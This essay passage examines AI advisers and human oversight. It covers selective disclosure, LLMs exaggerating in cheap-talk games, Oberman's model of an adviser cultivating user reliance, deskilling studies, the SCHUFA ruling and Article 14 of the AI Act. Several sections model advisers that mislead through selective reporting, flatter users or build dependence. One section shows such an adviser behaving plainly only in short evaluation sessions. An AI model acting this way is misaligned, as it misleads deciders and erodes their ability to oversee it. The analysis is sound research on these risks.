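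They also describe a problem that seems serious for language models. Suppose the good type of adviser never sends a certain message and the bad type sometimes does. When that message first appears, it is a sign of the bad type, and no number of clean tests gives a reason to act on it. A model that writes free text constantly produces new messages, so an auditor has to group them into kinds and hope the groups are right. The method also assumes that the adviser can't influence the sample and stays the same afterwards. Hidden instructions or different behaviour under test would violate these assumptions.

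### Ten tests and three passes

An adviser that never states a falsehood can still mislead a decider who doesn't know how it chose what to report. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe product passes each test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. An AI adviser runs ten tests and shows the decider three passes.

Each pass is twice as likely if the product is safe. Taken at face value, three passes multiply the odds of safety by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the decider's belief in safety rises from 50% to 8/9, or 89%. But suppose the AI shows three passes whenever it has at least three. A safe product gives it three or more passes in over 99.9% of cases, and an unsafe one in 83% of cases. The correct belief is therefore

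0.999 / (0.999 + 0.833) = 0.55.

She learns almost nothing from the three passes, although each is genuine, because the other seven results could be mostly passes or mostly failures. The probability that the product is safe is 97% if the full record is eight passes and two failures, but 2% if it is four passes and six failures.

Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which a buyer has time for only some of the seller's results. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer allows for this. An official who reads four pages on ten thousand letters is in a similar position, but she may not know how many results the AI had to choose from. She could ask for eight passes instead of three. If the AI can run only ten tests, eight passes justify a 98% belief that the product is safe. If it has secretly run thirty, even an unsafe product will pass eight of them 96% of the time, and her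 belief should be only 51%. So she needs to know the number of tests at least as much as she needs more passes.

People often fail to correct for the selection behind what they see. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) cites experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Farina and colleagues in which people were not sceptical enough and partly ignored this selection. It also models a display that could help, in which an editor assigns each study a place on a panel in advance, so that a suppressed result leaves a visible gap. With this display, the AI adviser would have to show ten boxes, three with passes and seven blank, and even an inattentive reader might ask about the blanks.

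Arieli and Stewart prove that an adviser can often do exactly as well as with full commitment, even if a fully rational decider can't find out how many tests the adviser ran. Suppose the prosecutor can always run one test, and after each test there is an even chance that he can run another. He runs them in private and can show the judge whichever results he likes, but he can't forge one. He chooses a test that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/11 of innocent defendants. He repeats it as often as he can and shows the judge one result, choosing one that points to guilt if he has it. By the end, he has such a result for 3/7 of innocent defendants, the same share as before. The judge understands all this, so when she sees a result that points to guilt, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants, the same number as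 under full commitment, so the prosecutor neither gains nor loses by keeping his tests secret.

Their result requires that the adviser can always run at least one test, and that the decider can respond in a way, such as acquitting, that the adviser likes no better than any outcome it is aiming for. If the prosecutor might be unable to run any test, he can no longer get 60 convictions. The judge has to acquit when the prosecutor shows nothing, since otherwise the prosecutor would always show nothing, and so some guilty defendants go free. With a 10% chance of no test, the prosecutor gets at most 54 convictions.

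*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) identifies cases in which hidden tests do hurt the adviser. In these cases, a further test could prove something that would win a better decision than the planned report does. The prosecutor is safe because his investigation clears only innocent people, and no further test could prove them guilty. The head of state is not safe, because the economy still has a 25% chance of being good when the vague report is unfavourable. The leader would therefore be tempted to test again in private and publish any proof, and a firm that expects this will read the lack of proof as bad news.

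### How language models report when honesty costs them points

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models behave like the advisers in cheap-talk theory. They used the standard model of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), in which the adviser's interests differ only partly from the decider's. The state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The adviser sees the state and sends a message, then the decider picks a number. The decider scores best by matching the state, and the adviser scores best when the decider's number exceeds the state by a fixed bias, b.

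Two rational players can't sustain exact reports, because the adviser would exaggerate and the decider would stop believing it, but they can sustain vague ones. With a bias of b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", and the decider responds by choosing the midpoint of the reported range, 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees exactly 0.26 would like the decider to choose 0.38, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no preference between the messages. Advisers who see lower numbers prefer the first message and those who see higher numbers prefer the second, so none has a reason to misreport. A smaller bias allows more intervals.

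The researchers gave eight models the state, the bias and the scoring rule and collected 39,569 messages. They used five levels of bias, including zero, and 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. Some prompts asked for honesty and others told the model to maximise its own score. The table compares the results with the theory. Information runs from 0, for a message that reveals nothing, to 1, for one that reveals the state completely. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its replies.

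| Bias | Intervals in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models' reports contained far more information about the state than the theory predicts, and stressing honesty or payoff in the prompt made almost no difference. The models typically reported the state plus their own bias, rather than the state itself. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A decider who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state, but one who takes the report at face value picks the number that maximizes the adviser's payoff.

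Even that decider does better than the theory would suggest. With a bias of 0.12, she is always off by 0.12, so her average squared error is 0.014, compared with 0.035 in the two-message equilibrium. Consistent exaggeration therefore does less damage here than strategic vagueness, even if nobody corrects it.

The stronger models could be strategically vague. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. The formula is standard, so the models may have remembered it instead of working it out. To check, the researchers also gave them a number of intervals for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium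 in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%.

Vagueness would not have helped these models, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues do not conclude that the models can scheme but prefer honesty. They scored the messages with a statistical decider that had already learned how each model's reports relate to the truth. An adviser loses points by being vague with such a decider, and giving the models the number of intervals lowered their own scores in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. How the same models would behave towards a decider that vagueness could fool remains untested. The game also gives the adviser only one number to report, so the adviser cannot leave out information in the way that hid the flooding letters from the official.

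## An AI that only answers questions: how reliance grows with use

The advisers discussed so far could only report, leaving the decider to act. Some researchers have considered this arrangement as a safety measure for AI systems far more capable than people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions, and Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle with bad aims can't carry them out itself, because somebody has to act on its answers and is always free to ignore them. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that an oracle would remain potentially dangerous, though it might be safer than an unrestricted AI. One worry is that a persuasive oracle could talk people into doing what it can't do itself.

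Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a slower danger that does not depend on any single persuasive answer. A driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she follows every turn and could not find the way alone. She was free to ignore each instruction, but that did not keep her habits from changing over hundreds of exchanges.

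### The growth of reliance

In Oberman's model, the adviser sends one message per round. The person either does what the message directs or does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance, ε, is the probability that she follows the message. At ε = 0 the adviser has no influence, and at ε = 1 it acts through her. After each round, her reliance changes to

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

The first term reduces reliance by a share δ each round. The second term is the effect of a message, which raises reliance by a share η of the gap between its current level and its maximum. η is high for a flattering or dependence-building message and zero for a plain answer.

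Suppose η is 0.05, δ is 0.02 and the person starts with no reliance. The first message raises her reliance to 5%. The second adds 5% of the remaining 95%, while 2% of her existing reliance fades, which brings it to 9.65%. Her reliance reaches 37% after ten rounds, 55% after twenty and 70% after fifty. It levels off where the gain equals the loss, at η/(η + δ) = 0.05/0.07, or about 71%. If the adviser then switches to plain answers, her reliance takes about 34 rounds to halve.

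Oberman defines a person's power as what that person can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. The definition assumes that the person chooses a plan, the adviser sends the messages that hurt her most, and her reliance stays at its current level. In the simplest example, she chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth nothing, and on her own she would always choose the hard task. If the adviser always directs her to the easy task, she still does the hard one whenever she doesn't follow the advice. If she follows the advice with probability ε, she can guarantee 1 − ε per round, which is 0.29 at 71% reliance.

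Her guarantee is just as low if the adviser is kind and always recommends the hard task. She earns 1 every round, but she could not protect herself if the advice changed. Oberman draws this point from the philosophical idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that being at another's mercy is already a loss. The defender of the hollowness objection argued similarly that the official lacks control if her adviser can stop reporting faithfully whenever it chooses.

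### When building reliance pays

Suppose the adviser's reward is the person's approval of each message. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser second-guess it less and so rate the same answer higher. In each round the adviser can give a plain answer, which earns full approval, or "cultivate" reliance with a slightly less useful message. Cultivating lowers approval by c now and raises it by α per unit of added reliance in every later round. The adviser's patience, γ, is the weight it gives each round relative to the one before.

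From zero reliance, cultivating once pays if γ is greater than

c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

Oberman's main example has α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and no fading, which puts the patience threshold at about 0.91. An adviser with a patience of 0.95 gives up 0.1 by sending its first cultivating message and gets back 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + ...) = 0.19. Each further message raises reliance by less, and the formulas imply that the adviser stops after 64 rounds, at 47% reliance. With a patience of 0.99, it continues until reliance reaches 90%.

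Suppose the relationship is split into sessions and reliance returns to zero after each one. In a fifteen-round session, a cultivating message in the first round adds 0.097 to the adviser's reward over the fourteen later rounds. Sending it reduces the reward by 0.1, so the adviser's best policy is never to cultivate. In a sixteen-round session the gain is 0.102, so the adviser sends one such message. The immediate harm is tiny, since reliance rises only to 1%. But an evaluator who tested this adviser in fifteen-round sessions would see only plain answers, even though the same adviser with the same reward would build up 47% reliance in an open-ended deployment.

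### What the safeguards protect

Before introducing an adviser, a ministry might check that its officials don't yet depend on it and that no single message can shift their behaviour much. Oberman proves that such a check can't limit the later loss, because the adviser's messages change the level of reliance the ministry measured. Inspecting individual messages doesn't help either. If an adviser tells a driver, "Your plan to take the ring road is excellent," she does what she intended anyway, but she may become more likely to follow the next instruction.

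The proof covers only a weak kind of check. Its test for individual messages allows any shift up to the person's current reliance. No message in this model can exceed that limit, so every message passes. A ministry that remeasured reliance every month could notice the growth and respond, but Oberman leaves such adaptive safeguards out of the analysis.

A cap on influence is stronger. The ministry could have officials decide four cases in five without the system, which would keep reliance at or below 20% whatever the adviser wrote. In the simple example, an official could then guarantee 0.8 per round. The protection is weaker when one bad choice affects later rounds. With a patience of 0.9, which Oberman also uses to weigh the person's future, the general bound for a 5% cap still allows the person to lose half of what she could have achieved. The adviser also still gains by cultivating reliance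 up to the cap.

A cap also doesn't undo what has already happened. Oberman proves this with a world that has a good state and a bad one that nobody can leave. Suppose an adviser urges a homeowner in every round to sell her house at a terrible price, and a cap holds her reliance at 5%. After fourteen rounds she has more likely than not sold it, even though she was 95% free to ignore the adviser in each round.

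The other safeguard is a memory reset, which returns reliance to a starting level after each session. If sessions are short enough, this removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance. It doesn't help someone who already trusts the adviser when the session begins, and like the cap it can't reverse past steering. In practice, a vendor can wipe the AI's memory but not the user's habit of following it, which carries over to the next session. The reset could still remove the incentive if the vendor's training rewarded approval only within a single session, because a message meant to build reliance would have too few rounds to benefit the adviser.

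Both safeguards have costs. A cap limits good advice along with bad, and a reset discards the context that makes a long-term assistant useful.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman's person either obeys a message or acts as if she had never read it. Real people often do something in between. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road the assistant never mentioned. An official may read a recommendation to approve the junction, work out what problem it is meant to solve and find a better solution. Oberman shows that someone who can use advice this way can always guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, so the model can overstate her loss of power. The two have equal power at zero reliance and at full reliance, but whether her power falls steadily in between is an open question.

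Reliance in the model also grows whether or not the advice is good. A real driver whose assistant sends her into a field will probably check the map next time. Oberman chose this assumption to get guarantees that hold however bad the advice is. The assumption is most realistic where mistakes stay hidden, as with the missing flooding letters. At the opposite extreme, Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge corrects perfectly for her adviser's motives.

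The adviser's incentive exists only if reliance increases approval, and there is some evidence that it does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which validate them more often than other people would. It also cites an analysis of real conversations in which users' beliefs or actions drifted from reality while the users rated the conversations favourably. These findings make it plausible that training on approval rewards dependence, but they don't show that any current model plans for dependence.

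Finally, Oberman measures every loss against what the person could do alone, and holds that ability constant. In practice, that ability may decline with disuse, even if the adviser is honest and doesn't try to encourage reliance. Oberman acknowledges this and notes that neither safeguard in the model prevents it.

### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must take over when something unusual happens. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve plans quickly and developers treat the approvals as signs of success. Further training then favours confident, easily skimmed summaries,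 which supervisors approve even more quickly. If this is right, something like Oberman's cultivation could arise even if no adviser plans ahead.

Their position paper reports no experiment of its own. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorise them. The evidence on skill is mixed. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises surveys that link heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking but can't show that anyone's thinking declined. It also cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI but, once they lost access, had no advantage and sometimes did worse.

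The best-known evidence from professional work comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen during examinations. The centres switched the system on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared two sets of examinations, both done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

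Before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, also below the original level, though that difference could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

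Something other than exposure to AI may have caused the drop, because the study didn't assign doctors to that exposure at random. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, which may have left doctors rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the rise to Poland suspending its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and may have changed the kind of patient they saw. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may only have changed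 their habits.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may watch less closely for them and pay more attention to inspecting the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

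A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
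|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate but can't rule out a smaller one. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues likewise found no decline in detection without AI. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) cautions that the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to separate the AI's direct effects from any skill they gained by using it.

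Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm may therefore be a habit of waiting for the AI's prompts, which fades when people stop using it, much as reliance does in Oberman's equation. That would be less serious than a permanent loss of skill, but only for people who stop. An official who uses a consultation tool every week is closer to the Polish doctors. She could read all ten thousand letters herself and still be worse at spotting the important ones than she was before she started using the tool.

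Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling practice with the AI switched off and auditing performance separately with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers could record their own view before seeing the AI's, and that employers could plant known errors in its output to see whether anyone catches them. For example, a ministry could occasionally remove a serious warning from a summary and check whether the official finds it in the letters before she signs. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results to judge staff.

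## A credit score and the bank's last word: the SCHUFA ruling

A company that supplies the information for a decision may have reasons to insist that someone else made the decision. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, made this argument in a dispute with a woman the court papers call OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

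SCHUFA predicts whether people will repay by grouping them with others who have similar characteristics. Nathan Genicot reports in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that SCHUFA told OQ her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors went into the score or how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions. On this view, SCHUFA was only advising the lender, and the rules on automated decisions did not apply to advisers.

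The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit score can be a decision, even though a bank makes the final decision.

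### Article 22

The ruling interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article covers any "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on a person or affects her to a similar degree. Such a decision is unlawful, whether or not she objects, unless it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Even then, she has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give her side and to contest the result. Under Article 15, she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

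*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging people's behaviour solely by automated processing.

The word "solely" suggests that a company could easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produces. European data protection authorities anticipated this in 2017, when they wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review". *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes their warning that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". SCHUFA, however, argued that calculating a score was not a decision at all, rather than claiming that a human had reviewed its scores.

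### The Court's reasoning

The CJEU checked three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a word the Court read broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, a poor score leads the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

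The test is whether a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. If it does, the agency has already made an automated decision by producing the score. The Court did not say how often a bank must follow the score for this to apply.

Because the Court treated the score as the decision, it could apply the word "solely" to SCHUFA's calculation without asking whether a loan officer at the bank had read OQ's file. On this reasoning, having more loan officers at the bank would not help SCHUFA if they still refused almost everyone with a poor score.

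The Court's other argument was that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores, so OQ could not get the explanation she was entitled to. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another issue the refusal.

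Under the ruling, agencies may still produce credit scores, but they need one of the three exceptions when lenders draw strongly on those scores. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German law on scoring qualified. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the law regulates how companies use scores and not how agencies produce them. If an exception applies, the agency too must offer human intervention, and its staff, unlike the bank's, can find out why a score is low.

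### What close agreement shows

The CJEU inferred who makes the decision from how closely outcomes follow the score. This is a test of something like real authority, since the bank always had the formal authority to lend to OQ. The ruling supports part of the hollowness objection because the court accepted that a party without the right to decide can, in effect, make the decision.

But close agreement is weak evidence of who is in control. Suppose two banks each receive 100 applications from people with poor scores, and each refuses 96. At the first bank, the loan officer refuses everyone because of their score, except four long-standing customers. At the second, the officer studies payslips, rent and existing debts, and concludes that 96 applicants cannot afford the loan. Both banks refuse poor scorers "in almost all cases", but only the first officer defers to the agency.

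An auditor could tell them apart by giving both officers copies of the same files with good scores in place of the poor ones. The results might look like this:

| Loan officer | Refusals with poor scores | Refusals with good scores |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the score | 96 | 0 |
| Makes her own assessment | 96 | 90 |

Changing the score alters 96 of the first officer's decisions and six of the second's. The auditor could also keep the score the same and change a fact in the file, such as by adding that an applicant has just lost her job. That should affect the decision of an officer who assesses applications herself, but not of one who follows the score. Using invented or closed applications would keep the test from affecting real loans.

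This experiment measures how much an officer depends on the score, not whether she decides well. A credit agency has seen far more borrowers than she has, so she may be right to give its score a lot of weight. To find out whether her own judgement adds anything, the bank could check how many of the people she approved despite poor scores repaid their loans. This would take a long time, because there are only four such people in 100. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, unless it lends to some of them anyway.

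The second officer's evidence must also be independent of the agency's. If her list of existing debts comes from SCHUFA, a false entry could both lower the score and worsen her own assessment of the applicant, so her agreement with the score would not confirm it. OQ had complained about this kind of false entry.

Agreement also can't show whether an adviser is steering the decider. The judge follows the report of the prosecutor's slanted investigation in every case, and she would follow a complete investigation just as closely. Low agreement can mislead too. If a bank used a lottery to approve a third of the applicants with poor scores, it would follow the score less often, but its staff would know no more about the applicants.

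The argument about the gap in the law is stronger, because it depends on who can explain the refusal. The second officer could tell an applicant that her rent and debts already take most of her income, while the first could only cite a score. Asking each bank for its reasons would therefore often distinguish the two officers without an experiment, though an officer who had followed the score might still invent plausible reasons afterwards.

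Genicot welcomes the ruling but sees a practical difficulty. The same score may count as a decision if a bank treats it as the only criterion, but not if the bank weighs it among several. The agency must inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how a bank, landlord, employer or insurer might use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and notes that US law already requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used.

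### Later European decisions

In February 2025, the CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about another agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check, although *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. According to Rijo's summary of the judgment, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must put that claim to the data protection authority or a court, and can no longer simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

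Such an explanation can also give the decider some informational independence. An applicant who learns that an old debt lowered her score can show the bank that she paid it off three years ago, which the loan officer could not have learned from the score. The transport ministry could also draw on the people affected by publishing its summary before the official signs. The residents who warned about flooding could then notice that their warning was missing. This depends on people knowing that they can object. It also depends on someone being willing to reconsider, even after a decision has been made, since OQ had already been refused the loan when she started asking questions.

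Data protection authorities have since applied the SCHUFA test. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes a September 2025 decision by the Austrian authority on the credit agency KSV1870. An energy supplier had confirmed a consumer's online application and then rejected it about a minute later. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved. It held that the agency had made an automated decision by supplying a decisive score, and that the supplier had made another by screening the application. The exception for contracts covered the supplier but not the agency, which had no contract with the consumer. The authority therefore prohibited the agency from scoring this person for automated decisions without consent.

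In the same month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had let a system reject credit card applications without human intervention and had answered applicants' questions with standard text. Uber, which had no outside adviser, received a much larger fine. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has stopped doing this and has appealed the fine, which the Dutch authority announced in October 2026.

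In all three cases the authorities found that no human had taken part, so they did not have to decide whether someone had deferred to the automated result or independently agreed with it. A bank would have been harder to judge if its loan officer had opened every file, spent five minutes on it and then refused nearly everyone with a poor score.

The European Commission has also tried to change Article 22, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Its proposal would have confirmed that a company may automate a decision that meets the article's conditions even if a human could have made it. According to Rijo, the Commission also tried to change the reading of the article as a prohibition. The digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council,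 which represents those states, announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. It then had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 keeps its present wording unless they agree to change it.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. Organisations may now automate significant decisions about people if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on using sensitive data such as health records. Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Whether a decision meets that definition depends on what the human reviewer does, which the CJEU could leave aside.

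The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, explained the phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* A reviewer should step in while she can still change the outcome, and should have the authority to change it. She should understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. She has to do this for every person, not just in occasional spot checks. Helping to design the system or typing in the data does not count.

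In guidance on recruitment, *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO adds that employers must review every candidate, not just those with high scores. If managers read only the 50 best-rated applications out of 1,000, the system alone has rejected the other 950 candidates. As with poor credit scores, the system's mistakes do most harm to people whose files nobody reviews.

These criteria would distinguish the two loan officers, even though both refuse 96 people, but they do less to ensure that a reviewer has information from outside the system. In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock had failed to read the employee's card, the manager would see the same false record. Knowing the system's limitations might prompt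 her to ask the employee, but the example does not mention this.

The draft also defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached through analysis that may influence what somebody does. That could include a credit score, so a British agency might still face an argument like OQ's. The ICO has yet to settle its guidance on AI and automated decisions, which it still described as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November.

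Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a higher standard. Its 14 September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee argues that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than simply accepting the system's output. Crick, who advises a government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission to act on that view and enough time to do so.

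Independence is the harder half of this standard to meet. Training could teach a loan officer how credit scores work, but she would still depend on the agency for the facts about OQ. To make her independent, the bank could give her payslips and bank statements, hide the score until she had recorded her own view, and let her speak to the applicant. At half an hour each, 10,000 applications would take 5,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three full-time officers. Many banks would rather automate openly, which UK law now permits, so a strict standard might add few human decisions. It would still help applicants, because a bank that could no longer pass off a quick approval as human involvement would owe them the safeguards for automated decisions.

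Reviewers may also be unable to do what such rules expect of them. Crick cites a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies often assume abilities people do not reliably have, and can give false reassurance about flawed systems.

The committee's standard is not yet law. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions in the committee's report, and notes that nothing changes unless the government accepts the proposals. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared when campaigners used the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, to complain about the delay.

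## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: what the human overseer must be told

The Joint Committee wanted British reviewers to be informed as well as independent. The EU's general law on AI systems, the AI Act, already specifies in some detail how informed a human overseer must be. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include exam scoring, CV sorting and some systems that control access to public services. Under the Act, the company that supplies such a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

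Suppose a benefits office uses a high-risk system to flag possible fraud, and an officer decides whether to stop the payments and demand money back. One flag concerns a hotel worker who earned €12,000 between June and September. She then claimed benefits from October to May and correctly declared that she had no income. The system has only her total earnings for the twelve months, so it estimates that she earned €1,000 every month and flags all eight months of her claim. Her payslips would show that she earned the money before her claim began, but they aren't in the file.

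### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Type | In the hotel worker's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Information | Learn that estimates are less reliable for irregular earners |
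| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Information | Learn not to trust the flag too readily |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Information | Learn what the flag means and how the system reached it |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Decision right | Reject the flag |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Decision right | Halt all flags |

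Clauses (d) and (e) give the officer full power to decide. Clauses (a) to (c) concern information, but nearly all of it is about the system, not the hotel worker. A warning about irregular earners helps only if the officer knows that this claimant is one, and the file shows only an annual total. Awareness of automation bias might make her reread the file, but she still couldn't tell from it whether the claimant's earnings were irregular.

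Clause (c) could help the officer more if the explanation shows that the system divides annual income by twelve, because she can then see the weak point and ask for payslips. But if it gives only "declared €0, estimated €1,000 a month", she may interpret it correctly and still stop the payments.

Even if the overseer knew exactly how accurate the system was, she would not know what to do with a particular flag. Suppose she knows that 80 out of every 100 flags are correct. If she accepts them all, she wrongly accuses 20 people. If she rejects 20 at random, she will on average clear four innocent people and 16 guilty ones, and still accuse 16 innocent people, making 32 mistakes instead of 20. To do better than the system, she needs evidence that distinguishes innocent claimants from guilty ones, such as their payslips.

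### What providers and deployers owe

Most of the officer's information comes from the instructions for use that the provider must write. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known or foreseeable risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups and what input data it needs. The input specification might be the most useful item for the hotel worker, because it could show the officer that the system never receives monthly earnings. She would still have to find out those earnings herself.

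The provider is also describing its own product. Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete and correct, but a provider can only warn about problems it knows of or could foresee. If it never tested the system on seasonal workers, the instructions may not mention them.

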